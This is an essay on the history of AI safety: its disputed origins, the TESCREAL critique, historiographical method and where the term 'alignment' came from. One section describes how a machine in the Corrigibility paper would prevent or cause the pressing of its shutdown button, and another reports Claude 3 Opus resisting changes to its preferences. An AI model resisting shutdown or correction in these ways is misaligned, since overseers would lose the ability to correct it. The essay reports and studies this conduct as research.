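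The singularitarians also reached people outside their own circle. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Russell later supplied much of the early history in Wikipedia's alignment article, so even a history that begins with Wiener and omits the singularitarians may owe something to them.

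The case for starting the history of AI safety in 2001 is much stronger than the case for July 2000, when the founders were working to build a superintelligence and safety was at most a quality they wanted it to have. By 2001, Yudkowsky had turned to designing a machine's goals. It hardly matters that he later disowned the result, since plenty of fields began with work that nobody now defends.

Other people were working on the problem by then, and some disagreed with the institute. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. He wanted machines to learn to value human happiness, which they would recognise from people's faces and voices, and governments to regulate AI. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, he called AI a much greater danger than nuclear weapons or viruses, and argued that society should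 manage it with the same safeguards. Kurzweil, an inventor who had popularised the singularity, thought no purely technical strategy would work because a greater intelligence could always get round measures designed by a lesser one. Hibbard answered that people could design the greater intelligence so that it would not want to get round them.

That is a fair statement of the alignment problem from someone who was not a follower of Yudkowsky. In 2003 Hibbard criticised the institute's guidelines for ignoring politics. Yudkowsky objected in turn that a machine built to produce happy faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Both criticisms were reasonable. Hibbard remained interested in politics, and his notes in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* include an unpublished 2018 letter to *The New York Times* about the danger of AI in social media advertising.

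Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, discussed AI alongside asteroids, bioterrorism and climate change in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He used cost-benefit analysis to ask what governments should spend on such risks. Luke Muehlhauser's judgement that Posner had worked independently carries some weight, because a former head of the institute had no reason to deny it credit. But Posner wrote about AI as one danger among many and did not specialise in it, so he fits the supporters' account of earlier authors quite well.

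The academics who studied machine ethics are harder to fit into this history. The philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues published a paper on artificial moral agents in 2000, the year the Singularity Institute was founded. In November 2005 the main American society of AI researchers held a symposium on machine ethics in Virginia, where participants discussed how a program could reason about right and wrong, for example when it advised doctors. These researchers had academic posts and peer-reviewed publications, and some made the subject their career, but few were thinking about superintelligence. If AI safety means preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, the Singularity Institute has a good claim to have started the organised work, but if it means getting machines to act well, the institute was one of several groups.

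### The same start as an indictment

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres also treat the singularitarians as founders, but of something they consider harmful. The seven movements in their acronym TESCREAL are transhumanism, Extropianism (an early organised form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading new kinds of minds through space), the rationalism of LessWrong, effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view, which Torres once held, that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now).

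In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres presents the seven ideologies as a single tradition with transhumanism as its "backbone". Torres regards the wish to redesign human beings as a form of eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Later transhumanists came to see artificial general intelligence as the quickest way to a utopia of immortality and abundance, but some of them then began to fear that it would kill everyone instead. Torres concludes that people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up share a vision and disagree only about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

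The full paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, introduces it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's answer, which distinguishes two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first tried to control who had children, while supporters of the second hope to improve people directly with new technology. Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of the first wave survive in the second, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing.

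The critics' claim that AI safety and the race to build AI grew up together is largely correct, and *The Plan to Singularity* supports it better than many of their own examples do. Its author wanted to create a superintelligence, abolish death, recruit millionaires and evade regulation, and within seven months he had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which insiders treat as the start of AI safety. Two of the institute's donors also backed AI labs. According to Truthdig, Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Peter Thiel helped to start OpenAI.

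The link to eugenics is weaker. Huxley used the word "transhumanism", but this does not show that anyone in 2000 got their aims from him, and Yudkowsky named Vinge. Torres's definition also covers adults who choose to alter their own bodies, which lacks the coercion that made eugenics notorious. The best evidence for the link is a passage by Nick Bostrom, which Torres quotes, on the possibility that humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom listed this among existential risks, and it closely resembles an old eugenic fear. The charge therefore fits some individuals better than the whole tradition. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views it describes, and that many people who work on AI don't know of the connection.

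One of the paper's arguments doesn't depend on the history of the singularitarians. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, such as reading X-rays, against the requirements of that job. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, and they want researchers to build AI for defined tasks.

### Does the origin matter?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies are mainly with AI safety, objects to the whole method. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he calls it "grievance archaeology" and argues that the important question is whether AI could really cause human extinction. His own case, which doesn't depend on who first believed its premises, is that people could build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to seize power, that they might do so fairly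 soon, and that its goals could differ from theirs unless somebody makes sure they don't.

Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. They quoted him calling superintelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but cut his addition that those were happening now and needed urgent attention. In response to the complaint that AI safety draws attention away from present harms, Häggström cites a preliminary study which found that interest in AI ethics rose during 2023, after two widely reported open letters about AI risk. He says this does not settle the matter.

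But Häggström concedes some of Torres's account of the people involved. The heads of leading AI companies endorse safety but race ahead anyway, and until about 2022 many safety researchers avoided discussing a slowdown. Häggström attributes their silence to a fear of looking like Luddites. The subject would also have been awkward in a movement that began with a plan to build advanced AI first.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that an outsider can see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the rest. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. The real disagreement is about facts, because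 anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years has reason to worry, even without a theory about the far future.

Häggström and Brennan are right that the origin of a belief cannot show whether it is true. Thinking otherwise is the genetic fallacy. Their reply works well against readers who dismiss the danger of AI because transhumanists were among the first to describe it. It works less well against the paper's main claim, which is about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. A goal's origin is relevant evidence about people's motives for pursuing it, though profit is an obvious rival explanation, and Truthdig's article includes it as one of the motives.

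Insiders have to accept that an early date does not make a warning true, just as descent from transhumanism does not make it false. The Singularity Institute's founders therefore get credit for starting work on the problem, but not for having been right about it.

### Retellings of 2025 and 2026

Supporters and critics agree on most of the people and documents, so recent accounts differ mainly in which ones they select. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, responds to the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published that year. Torres starts with Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast that the singularity would come in 2021, then adds a later forecast that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. Torres portrays Yudkowsky as having spent decades wrongly predicting the end of the world. Yudkowsky's record on dates is poor, but in *The Plan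 to Singularity* he treated 2010 as a cautious deadline, not the most likely date, and allowed that both technologies might take longer. Torres may be relying on something blunter that Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere.

Adam Becker, a science writer, concentrates on Kurzweil instead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, Becker cites Kurzweil's 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty, and notes that this doesn't seem to have worked out. A history centred on Kurzweil makes the singularitarians look afraid of dying, while one centred on Yudkowsky makes them look like people who frightened themselves.

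The newer version of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in a copy from January 2026, is the most flattering of these retellings. Its summary credits Yudkowsky's writings of 1998–2002 with laying "the groundwork for the AI alignment problem". The row for a design document of September 2000 describes an AI that could improve itself without departing from its "human-aligned goals", while the older version only records the document's publication. By Yudkowsky's own account, he was only beginning to think about a machine's morality that year, so the new wording moves the institute's concern for safety back to its first weeks and leaves out the enthusiasts.

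*Timeline of AI safety* is more explicit about this, describing the years after 2013 as a "separation from transhumanism", which implies that the field had been attached to it. Supporters can use the phrase to argue that Torres is describing a movement that AI safety has left behind. When the institute sold its annual Singularity Summit in December 2012, the commentator Joshua Fox said the event had always been "off-topic" for it. The mask in Torres's title implies that the separation was only for show. The mission statement of 2013 gives Torres some support, because the institute kept the option of building a superintelligence itself. But the statement is poor evidence about the many researchers who have since entered the field through universities and AI companies and may never have heard of the plan to finish by 2010.

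## What makes something a beginning: likeness, influence, institution or name

People who argue about when AI safety began often agree on the facts but mean different things by a beginning. A historian can start with a text that resembles later ideas, a person who influenced later researchers, the first organisation or sustained body of work, or the point when the field got its name. In many subjects, these starting points are decades apart. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, other biologists took them up in 1900, and William Bateson proposed the word "genetics" in 1905, so a history of genetics could reasonably begin in any of those years.

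People can easily switch between these criteria without noticing. In the 2014 LessWrong discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, readers considered a short piece in which Stuart Russell urged AI researchers to solve what he called the value alignment problem. One reader asked whether Russell had ever dealt with MIRI. The reader thought that persuading Russell would be a major accomplishment for MIRI, but that if he had reached his view alone, MIRI still deserved praise "for getting there first". MIRI would therefore get credit whether or not it had influenced him. Other readers pointed out that Russell's 2009 textbook named Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, who had written about the drives that AI systems would develop. Russell therefore very likely knew their arguments, but he could still have formed his view from his own work.

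The table applies the four criteria to the main candidates. "Documented" means a dated text supports the entry, and "guess" means someone inferred it.

| Claimant | Likeness | Influence | Organisation or body of work | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Documented: machines take control (1951). Guess: concern about badly chosen goals | Guess: wartime talks with Good | None on safety | None |
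| Wiener | Documented: a machine's purpose may differ from what people want (1960) | Documented: Samuel's reply (1960) and a citation by Dafoe and Russell (2016). Guess: any effect on the singularitarians | None on safety | None |
| Good | Documented: machines need the right aims (1959), and they design better machines (1965) | Documented: Vinge quoted him (1993). Guess: the institute's founders had read him | Called for an association (1970) | "Intelligence explosion", which names one idea in the field |
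| Singularity Institute | Documented: a design for a machine with good goals (2001) | Documented: Russell and Norvig's textbook cites Yudkowsky (2009). Guess: this changed Russell's mind | Documented: July 2000, though its founders wanted to build AI | Documented: "friendly AI" (by 2001) |

No candidate has the strongest claim on every criterion. Wiener has the best claim on likeness if the field is about machines' purposes, Good has the best-documented influence on the singularitarians, and only the Singularity Institute was an organisation. Even a documented likeness involves some judgement, because a later reader has to decide what the text resembles.

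### Reading later ideas into earlier writers

The British historian Quentin Skinner distrusted histories that depend on likeness. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), he complained that historians expected to find certain doctrines in old books and then assembled them from stray remarks. For example, commentators had credited Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, with a view on the separation of powers, a doctrine that others worked out long after he died. Skinner proposed that nobody can have meant something they could never have accepted as a description of what they meant.

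By that standard, Wikipedia's editors go too far when they list Turing among people who think existential risk from AI needs much more attention. Turing would have recognised the prediction that machines would take control, but he never asked anyone to work on preventing it. The claim that Wiener stated the alignment problem meets the standard better. He would have needed the word "alignment" explained, but his sentence about purposes describes much the same problem, so he would probably have agreed that he had stated it. The claim that the Singularity Institute's founders "founded the first AI safety organisation" meets the standard less well than the one about Wiener, because it does not describe what they meant to do in July 2000, as Yudkowsky's own account of those years makes clear.

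Skinner also objected to historians who blame a writer for lacking a doctrine. When Wikipedia's editors remark that Minsky and Good did not call for action, they judge two scientists by the standards of a later campaign. (In Good's case the remark is also wrong.)

But historians cannot do entirely without hindsight, as the American philosopher Arthur Danto explained in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). His best-known example is the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." It is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. Danto imagined a perfect chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, but would still never write that sentence. Similarly, "Aristarchus anticipated Copernicus" describes a Greek astronomer in terms of a book that appeared eighteen centuries later.

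The claim that Wiener stated the alignment problem in 1960 can therefore be true as a comparison with the present but false as an account of what he thought he was doing. A history that gives only the comparison leaves out too much. In *Timeline of AI safety*, the row for Wiener's article gives only its title and what other people wrote about it in 2013 and 2016, including that it resembles the thinking of "AI safety leader Eliezer Yudkowsky". The row omits the checkers program and the missiles.

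Danto's argument also means nobody can settle the list of precursors yet. Historians could not call the war that began in 1618 the Thirty Years War until it had ended. If the worst harm from AI comes from governments misusing obedient machines, future historians will probably quote Wiener on the people in command rather than on the purposes of machines.

### Four views of an off switch

In *On Theoretical Sociology* (1967), the American sociologist Robert Merton called the search for early versions of known ideas "adumbrationism", from a word for foreshadowing. He distinguished three degrees of likeness. In a prediscovery, the earlier writer had essentially the same idea. In an anticipation, the ideas overlap, but the earlier writer did not draw the same conclusions. In an adumbration, the earlier idea only dimly resembles the later one, and the writer drew almost no conclusions from it.

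The off switch is a good test of these distinctions, because Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote about switching machines off, and MIRI's researchers later turned the subject into mathematics. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score, and whose programmers can press a button to shut it down. They looked for a way of scoring outcomes that would meet five conditions:

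1. The machine shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or try to make people press it.
4. Any machines it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its ordinary job.

The obvious method is to give the machine its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the machine will sacrifice some of its score to stop people from pressing the button, and that if the reward is too high, it will do the same to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

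A cleverer method keeps adjusting the reward so that the machine's expected score is the same whether or not anybody presses the button. The machine then has no reason to interfere in these simple ways, but it plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its expected score is 5 if it only watches, but it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the machine calculates an expected score of 10 for this plan and builds the arm. It also won't give up even a tiny part of its score to make sure that other machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues did not find a solution.

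Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power is at most an adumbration of this problem, because he did not ask whether the machine would object. Wiener's difficulty, that an operator may not know when to press the switch, would arise even if the machine had no reason to stay on. Good came closest in 1970, when he described a machine that looks after its operators and later replaces them with robots. This is an anticipation in Merton's sense, because the machine acts to stay in control. Good thought people should watch the machine's motivation, but he did not work out how to design one without a motive to stay in control, which is the main question in *Corrigibility*.

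Soares and colleagues cite none of these three men. For the machine's motive, they cite work by Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom from 2008 and 2012. The oldest item in their references is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory of expected utility that the paper uses. A history that followed this paper's citations would therefore begin with game theory. *Timeline of AI safety* has a row for von Neumann, but for his work on self-reproducing machines.

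MIRI's researchers sometimes attach little importance to who came first. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. They write that well-informed people already expected this in the 2000s, and that a science fiction writer may have thought of it in the 1940s. Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives supports the first date. One candidate for the second is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which an inventor tries and fails to stop the over-protective robots he created.

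### When precursors count as evidence

Merton thought early versions of ideas had some value. He had argued in 1961 that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. Muehlhauser defended his list of early writers on AI risk partly on similar grounds. If unconnected people arrived at the same worry, it is unlikely to be peculiar to one subculture. That would be a good reply to anyone who thinks the worry came only from transhumanism.

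A list of names doesn't show that people discovered an idea independently unless there is evidence that they had no connection. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, and Turing and Good were colleagues. Lukasiewicz reworded Good's opening sentence, Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky read Vinge, so these seven names may represent only two or three independent discoveries. Posner is a better example because Muehlhauser looked at his analysis and judged it independent.

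Influence is also hard to prove. Skinner suggested that the two writers' ideas must be genuinely similar, that the later writer could not have found the idea in anyone else's work, and that coincidence must be unlikely. The claim that Yudkowsky learned about the intelligence explosion from Good fails the second condition, since he could have found it in Vinge. Butler's influence on Turing is easier to accept because Turing himself named *Erewhon*. For most pairs of writers, the evidence proves neither influence nor independence, and a historian should usually avoid claiming either.

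People who compile lists of precursors look for people who worried about intelligent machines. Arthur Samuel thought carefully about whether his checkers program was a step towards dangerous machines and decided that it was not, and *Timeline of AI safety* has no row for him. Without a count of people like Samuel, nobody can tell how often clever people who thought about intelligent machines became worried.

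### One set of events, six first dates

Even if historians agreed on every event, they could change how the history looks by choosing a different first date. The table shows how far three later events fall through histories that start at different dates and end in 2026, as a percentage of each history's length, counted in whole years.

| The history begins with | Singularity Institute (2000) | *Superintelligence* (2014) | ChatGPT (2022) |
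|---|---|---|---|
| The Golem of Chełm, 1630 | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Butler, 1863 | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| Turing, 1950 | 66% | 84% | 95% |
| Wiener, 1960 | 61% | 82% | 94% |
| Good, 1965 | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| The Singularity Institute, 2000 | 0% | 54% | 85% |

A reader who starts with the golem sees a fear that is almost four hundred years old and not tied to any particular person. All the organised work falls in the last 7% of that period, so progress looks either explosive or very late. Starting with Butler makes the history shorter but has much the same effect. Writers and satirists are still the main people concerned with the subject for most of that time, and the institute's founders look like people who finally took an old warning literally.

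A history that starts with Turing, Wiener or Good makes the worry about as old as computer science and attributes it to famous scientists. The institute then appears more than halfway through, as their successor. Progress looks slow because the field seems to have existed for decades before anyone founded anything. Dafoe and Russell were right when they wrote in 2016 that nobody had solved the problem Wiener stated in 1960, but a reader could easily imagine 56 years of failed attempts, even though hardly anyone was trying for most of that time.

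The choice between these three men makes little difference to the field's apparent age. It moves the institute's founding only from 66% to 57% of the way through the field's history. It affects the field's apparent subject much more, because Turing wrote about machines taking control, Wiener about the purposes people give them, and Good about machines that design better machines.

A history that starts in 2000 credits the institute's founders with starting the field and treats everyone else as joining later. In this version, the field is 26 years old and has grown from three people with a website to safety teams at large companies and government institutes in several countries. That looks like rapid progress, at least in the number of people working on safety. Critics can use the same starting date to hold the founders responsible for everything that followed.

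All six of these histories could be free of false statements. A better measure of progress would be the total years people have spent working on the problem, which would give little weight to any period before 2000.

### Who named alignment

The origin of a name should be easier to establish than influence, because anyone can look up who used a phrase first. "Friendly AI" is fairly easy to trace, since Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute were using it by 2001. The term describes a machine somebody hopes to build, whereas "alignment" describes a problem people can work on without planning to build a superintelligence.

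The origin of "alignment" is less clear, and people who were there have probably misremembered it. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the 2014 paper *Corrigibility* introduced the term "AI alignment problem". They recall that they had previously called it the friendly AI problem and that others called it the control problem. But the version of *Corrigibility* that Soares and colleagues published in January 2015 does not contain the word "alignment". It uses "aligned" twice, once about a system's interests and once about its motivations, without defining it. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced *Corrigibility* on 18 October, contains neither word. The October draft could have used the phrase elsewhere, but it would be odd for researchers to introduce a term and then delete it before publication.

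Russell (2014) used a similar phrase four weeks after that announcement, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment posted on the website Edge on 14 November. He argued that AI researchers should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than for intelligence alone. He thought they would need to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems, and compared it to containment in nuclear fusion, which is part of fusion research rather than a separate subject. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reproduced the passage on its website as Russell's description of the institute's own position. At least two groups, at Oxford and at MIRI, were therefore ready to claim Russell's comment.

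On 23 December MIRI released a research agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) defines an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". *Corrigibility* is first in the agenda's list of six supporting papers, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares later credited that paper with the term. Their claim fits the agenda much better than the paper, but the agenda came out more than five weeks after Russell's comment.

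*User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) put the words "value" and "alignment" together before Russell or MIRI did. It starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) has to delegate a task to another (the agent) who may want something different. Shapiro and Schachter made the user the principal and a machine the agent, and considered the added difficulty that the two do not see the task in the same terms. They identified conditions necessary for trust between user and machine, and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions. The problem they studied is close to the usual definition of AI alignment today, and it has nothing to do with superintelligence.

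The paper had little influence, however. A LessWrong user who traced the term's history in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* counted only 18 citations, and could not tell whether Russell had got the phrase from it. According to the same user, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked up the term from Russell, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. In 2018 the researcher Rohin Shah used it to name a newsletter, and LessWrong's developers used it to name the Alignment Forum. The user cites no letters or messages showing that Bensinger got the term from Russell, so that link is still a guess.

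The same user says that Wikipedia editors renamed the topic of "motivation control" as "alignment" in April 2020. An outline on Wikipedia's talk page from 7 April supports the date. In it, WeyerStudentOfAgrippa wrote that the section on motivation control was about alignment and could take that name.

People had practical reasons for preferring the new word. In the LessWrong discussion of Russell's comment, one reader recommended it to MIRI as "a branding suggestion". The reader argued that a company whose trading software rewrites itself would want proof that the software will still try to make money, even if the company's managers had no interest in the fate of humanity. Arbital's *AI alignment*, a page on a now defunct site that Yudkowsky helped to create, objects to the older terms. It argues that "control problem" sounds like a fight with a machine that already wants the wrong thing,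 and that "AI safety" sounds like an optional extra, although engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" separate from their theory of how to build bridges. Russell had made almost the same argument about fusion.

Russell himself later dropped the name for "provably beneficial AI" and put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* in 2019. But by then the idea was part of his textbook. According to a LessWrong post on the textbook's fourth edition, the 2009 edition reported what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro thought, while the fourth, from 2020, explains the problem in the introduction in Russell and Norvig's own words.

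The earliest use is therefore Shapiro and Schachter's. Russell made the phrase the name of a task for AI researchers, and MIRI and its readers did the most to make a shortened form of it the name of a field. A historian who begins with the name has to choose between 2002, 2014 and 2018, which is the same kind of choice as between Wiener, Good and the Singularity Institute.

### Academic histories

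Burden et al. divide their academic history of "AI existential safety" into speculation before 2000, formal work from 2000 to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a modern period of experiments and wider debate. *Timeline of AI safety* has similar periods, but for different reasons. It puts a break at 2000 because people founded organisations, whereas Burden et al. put one there because researchers began to use decision theory and probability to reason about AI.

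The date suits the compilers' reason better. In 2000 the institute's founders had a plan but no formal theory. Burden et al. describe the founders' mission that year as building safe advanced AI, which makes the concern for safety look earlier than it was. If the criterion is mathematical work on keeping machines under control, *Corrigibility* is a much clearer example than anything from 2000. Burden et al. discuss it in their second period, although it came out after *Superintelligence*, the book that ends that period.

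Burden et al. also present the history as progress, with later researchers questioning the founders. For example, Christiano argued against expecting sudden leaps in AI because a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version. Burden et al. accept much of this but think that gradual progress could still end in catastrophe. They include Turing, Good and Vinge among their early thinkers but leave out Wiener, whose argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap and would have fit their later sections.

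*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is a history of a community. It appeared in *First Monday* in the same month as Gebru and Torres's paper. Ahmed and her colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to agree on what counts as knowledge, looking at online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community, whose recruitment and research supported each other.

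By this criterion, Turing and Wiener did not begin AI safety, because no such community existed in their time. The account fits *Timeline of AI safety* very well, since the timeline's highlights for 2017 and 2018 include a prize for alignment research, a newsletter, a podcast and a forum. It fits less well with engineers who work on AI reliability and have never read LessWrong.

Those engineers are central to *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), in which Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. They found much work on practical problems with existing systems, such as inputs designed to fool a program and the difficulty of explaining how a neural network reaches its answers. They argued that this work continues older practices in engineering safety. They also argued that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes some researchers, misleads the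 public about the field, and makes people who doubt the risk resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's argument suggests a history that begins with engineers who kept aircraft and power stations from failing, though they were not mainly writing a history. The choice of sources matters here too, because a review of journals and conferences will find academic engineers, much as a timeline based on LessWrong will find the concerns of its users.

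The meeting where Shapiro and Schachter presented their paper would fit well in such a history. It was a 2002 symposium of AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers. AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* lists papers on topics including safe reinforcement learning, cars that adapt to their drivers and learning systems for critical missions. *Timeline of AI safety* has three rows for 2002, two for Yudkowsky's AI box experiments and one for Hibbard's book. It has no row for the symposium, although it includes the same society's 2005 meeting on machine ethics.
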